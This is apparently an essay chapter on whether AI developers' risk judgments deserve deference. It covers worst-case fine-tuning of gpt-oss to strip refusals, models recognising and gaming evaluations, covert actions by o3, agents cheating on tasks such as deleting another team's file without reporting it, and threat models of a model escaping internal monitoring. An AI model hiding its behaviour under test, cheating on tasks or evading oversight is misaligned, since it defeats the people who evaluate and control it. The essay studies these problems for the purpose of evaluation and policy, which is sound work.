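The best public example of elicitation by insiders is OpenAI's work before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone would be able to retrain the model after the release, and OpenAI could not take it back, so the company tried to build the most dangerous version that an attacker could make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They retrained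 gpt-oss with the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing, search the web and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests and remained below human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the model was about level with o3.

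For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, which made little difference. In more realistic simulated networks, the model solved nothing without hints, before or after the training. It failed mostly by wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising ideas too soon, problems that have little to do with security. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts unnoticed when searching a copy of open-source code, but would risk detection when attacking a live system.

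OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's "field-leading training stack" had not brought the model to the level the company calls High. A model at that level could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to two ordinary measures, removing refusals and adding a web browser. An outside institute could do both if it had the weights or the developer's help. Few outsiders could have matched the training system or the budget, which seems to strongly support the case for insiders. But the proprietary system was most relevant to hacking, and it improved the model's hacking very little, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained the model heavily for general computer work.

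OpenAI's result is also a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons it might be too low: the training sets were small, they included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and the scaffolds were simpler than ones other researchers had already found to work. Some of that scaffold research came from outside OpenAI. METR reviewed OpenAI's method and published a summary in October 2025. Because the weights are public, any well-funded group that thinks OpenAI didn't try hard enough can make a stronger attempt of its own.

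### When a model recognises the test

Elicitation can also go wrong when a model notices it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. It can arise without training in deceit. Apollo Research attributes it to models' general ability to reason about their own circumstances, which they develop during training because it helps them pursue goals.

Some models speculate that they are being tested. Testers usually find this speculation in what a model writes before it answers. METR found it when evaluating GPT-5, an OpenAI model, because METR had access to the model's reasoning. Apollo lists later models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that also speculated in writing about being tested.

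A simple calculation shows how far this can distort a measurement. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate b when it takes a situation to be real, that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in a share q of the runs. The tester will measure a rate of

m = (1 − q) × b

If the measured rate is 2 percent and the model suspected a test half the time, the true rate is 4 percent. If it suspected a test nine times out of ten, the true rate is 20 percent. To correct the result, the tester has to know how often the model suspected a test, and can't learn that from the model's answers alone.

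Real models do not behave this simply. OpenAI's o3 still took some covert actions when it remarked that it might be in a test, and it took them almost twice as often when researchers deleted the remarks. Written remarks are also a poor guide to q. Anthropic's probes of Mythos Preview detected unspoken awareness of being tested about eight times as often as written awareness. In another analysis, Anthropic translated activations into sentences and found signs of awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned a test.

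When Anthropic weakened the activations associated with recognising a test in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators need to be able to do the same. It asked for access to a model's unedited reasoning and activations, permission to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and any control that a company uses in its own tests to make the model less aware that it is being tested. Apollo tests models professionally and would benefit from wider access, but it is right that evaluators cannot run this kind of test with queries alone.

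Still, an evaluator who can see activations may misread them. In the auditing game, probes for deception correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to an honest model that the red team had trained to use too many double negatives. The blue team did not trust the probes, so it ignored evidence that would have improved its guesses. A frontier developer has more practice with such probes on its own models, but there is little public evidence of how often it misreads them.

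### When the tasks are too easy

Even complete access to a model cannot make up for a test that is too easy. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes about half the time, by fitting a falling curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR was running out of tasks long enough to test Mythos Preview. In January 2026, it had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but only to 31 (METR, 2026). None takes a person more than 30 hours, so the top of the interval for Mythos Preview is almost twice the length of the longest task. More time with the model or access to its activations would hardly have narrowed that interval.

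The choice of curve also affects the estimate. METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent, enough to reduce 16 hours to about 10.5. The choice of tasks often adds uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the interval should be taken seriously. METR added that a time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a given success rate, not how long the model can work alone.

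Harder tasks take a long time to prepare. To time just one expert attempt at each of fifty 40-hour tasks, an evaluator would have to pay for 2,000 hours of work, about one person's working year.

Insiders also have difficulty finding out what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. But its staff solve hard problems every day that outsiders don't have, and the company built its CoBench test from them. It could share those problems confidentially with an evaluator. Choosing good problems and grading the answers would still take skill, but the engineers who solved the problems could help with both.

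### Testers outside the companies

METR, Apollo and UK AISI have tested frontier models that the public could not yet use. Skilled visitors can find out a lot in a short time, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. In six days at OpenAI's offices, three outsiders established that about 1,200 of the company's AI agents had used the unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

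Others work mainly with released models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 safety tests and reports on 78 models. One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

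The share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch, gives 4.1 percent for both of Anthropic's leading models and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

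A developer that tests only its own models would not have learned that another company's model cheats nearly eighty times as often. Gray Swan also has a resource that no company's safety team can easily match. Since September 2024 it has run 19 public contests in which people try to break AI models' safeguards, and paid more than a million dollars in prizes. The contests have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. Many participants are amateurs, as many real attackers would be.

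The cheating test, though, measures what a model tends to do, not the most it can do. A low rate is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. A rate of 0.8 percent could come from a model that rarely cheats or from one that often recognises a test scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should help a little, but someone would have to examine the model's reasoning and activations to tell which explanation is right.

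### Separating skill from machines and permission

Much of the insiders' apparent skill at elicitation comes from having permission. A developer's staff can fine-tune a closed model, remove its refusals and read its activations because the developer owns it. METR and Apollo know how to do most of this but need the developer's consent. Under the disclosure test, this part of the insiders' advantage depends on secrecy.

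The developer would still have an advantage in computing power. Repeated attempts at long tasks are expensive. According to METR's report on the investigation, the three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of the company's models in their experiments, which OpenAI provided for free. A small institute could not often afford this, and a university could not afford a fine-tuning effort like the one on gpt-oss. The advantage lasts because it depends on equipment, but a government could buy computing time or require developers to lend it. Having more computing power does not mean that the company's staff would interpret the results better.

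The developer's staff probably keep some advantage in skill over outside evaluators. They have spent months with the model and know which prompts suit it, and those who run reinforcement learning every day will use it better than outsiders who have only read about it. They could teach outsiders some of this in a few weeks. The value of the rest is unknown because no one has given an inside team and an outside team the same model, computing power and time, and compared what they found. That comparison would cost much less than training a frontier model.

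Outside evaluators can gain experience with models from several companies. Apollo, for example, has worked with all the frontier companies on pre-release tests, so its staff can notice when a method that reveals what one company's model can do fails on another's. A developer's testers mostly see a single family of models, all trained in much the same way.

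## Parts of a risk estimate that do not come from the model

Unreleased models, internal data, training experience and skill at elicitation help insiders understand a model. The size of the catastrophic risk depends on facts about the most capable models, which is Premise 1 of the argument for deference. But it also depends on facts about attackers, laboratories, computer networks and hospitals, and AI companies have no special knowledge of most of these.

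### Multiplying out a misuse estimate

Misuse means that people deliberately use a model to cause harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the yearly harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm a successful attack does. Splitting the chance of success into parts gives

expected harm per year = N × k × m × o × f × H

N is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, and k is the chance that any given one of them would have the know-how without AI. The model multiplies that chance by m. o is the chance that the attacker then overcomes other obstacles, such as getting materials, and f is the chance that defences fail. H is the harm if all this happens.

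Suppose that two people a year attempt an attack, that each has a 1 percent chance of having the know-how, and that the model makes this five times more likely (m = 5). If o is 10 percent, f is 50 percent and a successful attack kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 500 deaths a year, compared with 100 without the model. The estimate would double if an evaluator found that m was 10, or if police found that four people a year were making attempts.

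| Factor | Who has the best evidence | What an AI company can add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts (N) | Intelligence services and police | Suspicious use of its own products |
| Help from the model (m) | The developer and evaluators with access; for a public model, anyone who can run a trial | Tests of unreleased versions and of versions without safeguards |
| Know-how and other obstacles (k, o) | Biologists for weapons, security researchers for hacking | Little |
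| Failure of defences (f) | Security firms, organisations under attack, public health bodies | How well its own safeguards work |
| Harm (H) | Public health bodies for epidemics, victims and insurers for cyberattacks | Almost nothing |

Some of the evidence in the middle column is also secret, but AI companies are not the ones withholding it. States classify what they know about other states' abilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but could not get much of the data they wanted because attackers publish very little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

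Insiders can also base their warnings on factors they are in no special position to judge. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on people who might use AI to kill millions. He worries that there are "potentially a large number of such people out there". A counterterrorism officer probably has better evidence than Amodei on N, the number of such people.

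The formula assumes there is only one way past each step, which can underestimate the risk. If an attacker has two independent ways past an obstacle and each works 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51 percent. The factors can also overlap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis may turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help solve. Part of o would then depend on the model.

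### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated factors like these for the danger that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Before assuming any new AI ability, Righetti put the chance at 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. This seventyfold range comes mainly from uncertainty about how many trained biologists would want to start such an epidemic and how often an epidemic becomes enormous.

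Righetti then supposed that an AI model enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus and also helped them plan an attack. The number of capable people rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rose only sevenfold, to 1.05 percent, because most of the newly capable people had no doctorate in laboratory biology and Righetti assumed that they were less likely to try. The increase adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. But even if a government were certain that a model had these abilities, the 90 percent range for the chance of an epidemic would still run from 0.15 to nearly 13 percent.

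Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimate and gave their own. Their typical answers were close to Righetti's, but some reviewers' 90 percent ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The ranges were also wider for questions further from the laboratory. The typical range was about tenfold for the number of capable people, a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and a thousandfold for expected deaths. Access to a frontier model would mostly have helped with estimating the number of capable people.

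*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger survey of 46 experts, also found that the model's abilities change the estimate substantially. The median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Outsiders can give that test to any model they can query.

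### What perfect knowledge of the model would add

A simple calculation shows how much access to the model could narrow an estimate. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the factors are independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of those logarithms add up:

σ(total) = √(σ(model)² + σ(attackers)² + σ(defences)²)

A standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms means the true value has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 3 of the best guess. The factor is 5 for a standard deviation of 0.7 and 10 for 1.0. The figures below are invented and treat the remaining factors as known.

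| | Model's help | Attackers | Defences | Total | Total with perfect knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Unfamiliar model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.86 |

For the familiar model, perfect knowledge of the model would narrow the likely error from a factor of about 10 to about 7. Perfect knowledge of the defences instead would narrow it to a factor of 5. For the unfamiliar model, perfect knowledge of the model would narrow the likely error from a factor of about 21 to 7. Access therefore matters most when people are much less sure about the model than about everything else, which is more likely for an unreleased model with new abilities than for one that millions of people have used for a year.

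An uncertainty of 1.0 about a model is plausible. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the flaws in one hacking test, then 71 percent after researchers gave it better supporting software, a fourteenfold difference.

The other two figures are realistic too. A 90 percent range whose upper end is 100 times its lower end corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6, and Righetti gives ranges that wide for both the share of biologists who would try and the deaths in an epidemic. In Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty. That result is tentative, because language models simulating experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for eight of the nine cyberattack models, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the numbers.

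The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the factors are independent, because people may be more willing to attempt an attack if they know that AI makes success more likely. Righetti found that expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only science graduates' success rate in the laboratory rose to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when only their willingness rose to one in a million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. In the familiar-model case, a correlation of 0.5 between the model's help and the number of attackers would raise the total to 1.11, and perfect knowledge of the model would reduce it to 0.82. Access is more useful with this correlation because learning about the model also provides information about the attackers.

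How much access helps also depends on the decision. A developer that wants to know how much a release would multiply the risk mainly needs m, since the other factors are much the same with or without the release. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile needs the product of all the factors. Anyone judging whether a fivefold increase is acceptable also needs it, because a tiny risk may still be tiny after a fivefold increase.

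### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Outsiders can measure m for a public model by giving the model to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

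Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.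 Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Experts and forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group's true completion rate would be about 17 percent at the top of its 95 percent interval, roughly ten points above the internet group's. Righetti uses an increase of that size as a danger sign, though for a harder task. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't quite rule it out.

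The interval for the main result corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26. Using that instead of 0.5 for the familiar model would give a total uncertainty of 0.90, which perfect knowledge of the model would lower only to 0.86. The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case because real attackers might be more skilled or have better software, though they would also have to obtain their own materials.

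The trial did not need an unreleased model, but it used models with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, which ordinary users can't arrange. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. So the researchers were not completely independent of the companies, though they needed far less from them than METR did for its work at Anthropic.

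Results on computer-based tests were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI outperformed experts on several written tests, and the models often did even better without the novices. A developer that looked only at such scores would probably have overestimated how much its model helped novices in a real laboratory.

The trial's reassuring result may not hold for newer models. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Someone would have to repeat the trial to learn how much this helps novices, and until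 then the uncertainty about m for current models is larger than 0.26.

### Judging an attack without the model that found it

In November 2026, outside experts had to judge a discovery made by Claude models that were not publicly available. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the models had found a theoretical quantum attack on the problems behind two of the new lattice cryptography standards. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect future quantum computers to break older encryption.

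Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, on November 16, two weeks before publishing them. The attack's running time grows roughly as

n^(c log n)

where n measures the size of each structured part of the lattice and c is a constant for a fixed number of parts. That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected for such an attack, so making n larger would add less security than they had thought. But the two standards keep n at 256 and add security by using more parts.

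According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits, even against the weakest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks need less computation, and even these are far beyond practical reach. CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. NIST (2026), which issues them, stated on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident.

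Neither body cited any test of the Claude models. The experts needed the mathematics and their own knowledge of the standards, and knowing how Anthropic had trained the models would have added almost nothing. Discovering a weakness and judging its consequences take different skills. An advocate of deference could point out that the discovery came from inside Anthropic, but Anthropic asked outside specialists to judge the consequences.

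CIRG depended on Anthropic to learn what the models had failed to find. The company reported no better non-quantum attack, and how reassuring this is depends on how hard it looked. CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they try, which systems resist attack and how much effort they spend on each. It also expects someone to improve the quantum attack soon, and people who can run the unreleased models may be the first to know.

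Two days after the publication, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Outsiders had to judge the threat without seeing the findings. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the affected systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that NIST's statement seemed to cover only Anthropic's published work. Filippo Valsorda, a respected cryptographic engineer, had to infer from the government's list of discouraged algorithms that the problem might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves. Without the findings, outsiders could not have judged the threat well even with a copy of the model, unless they had used it to make the same discoveries.

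### Loss of control inside a company

Premise 1 is strongest for a model that acts against its developer during training or internal use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why this differs from misuse. If tests show that a model would help attackers, its developer can prevent that by not releasing it, provided nobody steals it first. But withholding a model does not stop it if it can already get around internal security and copy itself to an unmonitored server.

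An estimate of this risk needs to cover what the model tends to do, which systems it can reach, whether the company's monitoring would catch it and whether staff would stop it in time. These are all facts internal to the company, and the July breach of Hugging Face showed that they can matter before a model is released. Suppose the uncertainty in the estimate, measured as standard deviations in powers of ten, is 1.0 for the model's tendencies, 0.7 for access and monitoring, and 0.3 for the response of the outside world. If these errors are independent, the total is 1.26. Perfect internal knowledge would lower it to 0.3, reducing the likely error from a factor of 18 to a factor of 2.

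Insiders do not have perfect knowledge, though. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring how a model would act in a new situation. Tests don't settle the question, because a model may recognise them and behave differently. If a company knew its own monitoring perfectly but could narrow its uncertainty about the model's tendencies only from 1.0 to 0.7, its total uncertainty would still be 0.76. Barnett and Thiergart offer no data for their argument, and part of it counts against deferring to the developer, because it implies that the developer may also be badly wrong.

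Facts outside the company also matter, because an escaped model needs computers to run on and the harm it does depends partly on how well other organisations defend themselves. But an outsider could not tell from expertise in public health or network security alone whether a model inside a company was likely to attempt an escape.

### Risks compared by their dependence on access

The ratings below are rough judgements. They concern access to the model or its developer, not to government secrets.

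| Risk | Facts that matter most | Dependence on privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| An attack method that a developer has published | The method and which systems are exposed to it | Low |
| A state weapons programme that uses a public model | The state's aims and abilities | Low, though intelligence services hold much of the evidence |
| A novice who uses a public model to make a biological weapon | Number of attackers, laboratory skill, public health response | Low to moderate; outsiders can run trials but need help to switch off safeguards |
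| Cyberattacks that use a public model | Number of attackers, defences, how well the model works with good tools | Moderate, and higher just after a new model appears |
| Theft and misuse of an unreleased model | The model's abilities and the developer's security | High |
| An attack method that a developer has found and kept private | The method itself | High until the developer shares it |
| Loss of control during training or internal use | The model's tendencies, what it can reach, how well staff monitor it | Very high |

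## Whether better evidence is a reason for deference

A developer has much better evidence than anyone else about whether its models might escape control. According to Premise 4 of the argument for deference, this is reason enough for outsiders to adopt the developer's judgment. People often defer to those with better evidence, and they are usually right to. For example, a patient who can't read an X-ray accepts the radiologist's reading. But the patient also assumes that radiologists interpret the image competently, report everything important in it and earn the same whatever they conclude. Philosophers have tried to state such assumptions exactly, and only some of them hold for frontier developers.

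### Five checks for a novice

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't test most of their claims directly, because the evidence is out of reach or too technical. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that the novice can use instead.

| Evidence | What the novice looks for | How frontier developers do |
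|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Which expert answers objections better | Anthropic publishes long arguments, but some depend on records that critics can't see |
| Agreement | Other experts who reached the same view independently | METR has agreed with several of Anthropic's overall ratings |
| Appraisals by other experts | Degrees, prizes, peer review | Strong on technical skill; nobody awards a credential for judging catastrophic risk |
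| Interests and biases | Whether the expert gains from one answer | A large financial stake |
| Track record | Past judgments that turned out right | Some on capabilities, almost none on catastrophes |

Agreement adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand of them add no evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Anthropic's August risk report included a review by the company's own model, Claude. Praise from Claude would have been weak evidence, but its criticism is more interesting. Mowshowitz reports that Claude's review included one of his own doubts, that a company which knows what it will measure tends to influence the result.

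METR's agreement carries more weight. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. In a review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again accepted the overall conclusion but disputed several of the claims supporting it. METR used evidence from Anthropic in both reviews, so its view was not fully independent, though for Opus 4.6 it also had its own measurements.

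Developers do worst on conflicts of interest. A company that judges its own model dangerous may have to give up selling or using it. To show how much such interests can matter, Goldman cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of cancer drugs, which found that 5 percent of the analyses funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits. Some of that difference may come from companies choosing to fund analyses of better drugs, but the difference is large enough to make a reader cautious.

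The direction of the bias depends on the claim. A low risk rating helps a company avoid regulation, while a claim that its AI is speeding up research may impress investors. So outsiders have reason to check a company's claims about capability as well as its reassurances about risk. They have less reason to doubt an admission that embarrasses the company without impressing investors, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months.

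Track record is of little use for catastrophes because they are so rare. Suppose that one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent. Three years without a catastrophe favour the first expert by a factor of only

(0.99 / 0.90)³ ≈ 1.33

Even ten years without a disaster would favour the first expert by a factor of only 2.6. Outsiders can learn more from predictions that can be checked within months, such as how fast models will improve, but skill at those may not carry over to judging whether a model will cause a disaster.

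### Letting a judgment replace one's own reasons

Someone who passes Goldman's checks deserves some trust, but the argument for deference goes further and requires outsiders to adopt the insider's judgment *in place of* their own. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave the standard account of this kind of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his account, a person has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following that person's directives than by working things out for yourself. The directive then replaces your own reasons on the matter, and you don't weigh it against them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that you may let another person's belief replace your own reasons if you conscientiously judge that this makes you more likely to reach the truth.

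There is a good argument for ignoring your own reasons when you consult an expert, because a novice who keeps making exceptions can easily lose much of the benefit. Suppose that an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, that you manage 70 percent, and that your errors are independent of the expert's. You will disagree on 34 questions in a hundred, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. If you overrule the expert in half of the disagreements, and are no better than chance at choosing which half, you will be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if you always defer.

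Developers might meet this standard on narrow technical questions, such as whether a model completed a task honestly. That would not give them authority over whether a risk is acceptable. Raz held that an authority should base its decisions on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. A developer deciding whether to release a model also considers revenue and what its competitors are doing, and neither reason applies to a foreign health ministry. Zagzebski's version doesn't help either, because it concerns what to believe and leaves open how much danger to accept. A government that fully believed a company's estimate would still have to decide for itself what to do about it.

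Raz also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, the total could be off by thousands without any sign of it. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at once that the sum is wrong, even if the error is tiny. Raz allowed that an authority's word might not be binding when it is clearly mistaken. Outsiders can't redo a developer's whole assessment, but they can look for clear mistakes in it.

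The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued against Zagzebski that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions we weigh along with our other evidence. This approach suits AI risk better because outsiders often have relevant evidence of their own, such as tests of public models and knowledge of attackers and defences.

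### Having evidence and reasoning well from it

A developer can have excellent evidence and still reason badly from it or report only part of what it found, just as a radiologist can misread a perfect X-ray or leave something out of the letter to the patient. Premise 4 concerns only the evidence and assumes that the reasoning and reporting are sound.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make outside evaluators' access useful now that key AI companies have promised it. The claim in its title applies equally to the companies' own staff, because access is only an opportunity to collect evidence. OpenAI had access to the logs in which its models discussed breaking out of their tests, and for weeks it did little with them. But access does make it more informative when a search finds nothing. If a capable team with full access searches hard for a problem and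 finds none, that is some evidence that there is no problem, whereas a team without access may only have been looking in the wrong place.

A company can also carefully test something that doesn't bear on its claim. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests asking exactly what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report does poorly on the last question.

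The company's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff to show that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. When METR judged this evidence inadequate in May, it pointed to weak links between the survey and the claim:

- **From AI research to every field.** The survey covered only AI research, which Anthropic used as an early proxy for other fields. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it.
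- **From replacing researchers to speeding up research.** A model could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. Nobody would call that full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously.
- **From "unlikely" to "very low".** Because the most sceptical answer covered every chance below 50 percent, METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

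The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the safety level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the most important question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor, but its earlier trials with programmers had made it sceptical that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work. In one from 2025, experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. This suggests that 16 such opinions can't support a claim as strong as "very low", though not that Anthropic's survey was biased towards finding the model safe, since the same mistake would lead staff to overrate a model.

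Five of the 16 participants first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 "unlikely" answers and one missing answer. METR's original review treated this as a significant issue. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

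METR rated none of the problems as critical and still agreed with the conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed without evidence from outside the report. A government that adopted Anthropic's rating in February would therefore have shared METR's eventual conclusion, but because of an argument that METR found inadequate. That gives the government little reason to expect the next rating to be right. The gap between "below 50 percent" and "very low" is also a clear mistake in Raz's sense, because anyone who reads the answer options can see it without knowing how the model works.

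### How selective reporting weakens a "safe" verdict

An insider with good evidence and reasoning can still mislead by reporting selectively, which quickly destroys the value of a reassuring report.

Suppose that an outsider gives a new model a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The insider has a test that is right 90 percent of the time, whether the model is dangerous or not, and the outsider hears only the insider's verdict. The insider may turn a share f of all "danger" results into "safe" ones. After a "safe" verdict, an outsider who knows f should put the chance of danger at

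P = 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9f) / [0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9f) + 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1f)]

The first bracket is the chance that the insider calls a dangerous model safe, either because the test missed the danger or because the insider reversed the result. The last bracket is the chance that the insider calls a harmless model safe.

| Share of "danger" results turned into "safe" | Chance of danger after a "safe" verdict |
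|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| One in ten | 5.0% |
| A quarter | 8.1% |
| Half | 12.6% |
| All | 20% |

If the insider reports just one unfavorable result in ten as favorable, the probability of danger after a favorable verdict nearly doubles. If the insider does this with every unfavorable result, the verdict gives no information, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 20 percent however good the test is. An outsider who trusted the insider in that case would lower the estimate to 2.7 percent, about a seventh of the correct figure.

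If the drug companies in Goldman's example had funded analyses of the same drugs as the nonprofits, the drop from 38 to 5 percent would mean that about 87 percent of unfavourable conclusions had disappeared. At that rate, a "safe" verdict would lower the outsider's estimate only from 20 to about 18 percent. Nobody has measured f for any AI company, and it could be close to zero.

Outsiders usually don't know f, and this hurts honest companies too. An outsider who thinks the insider is equally likely to be completely honest or to turn every result should also end up at 12.6 percent. So an honest company gets much less credit for its good test than it deserves, and has its own reason to let someone confirm that it reports everything.

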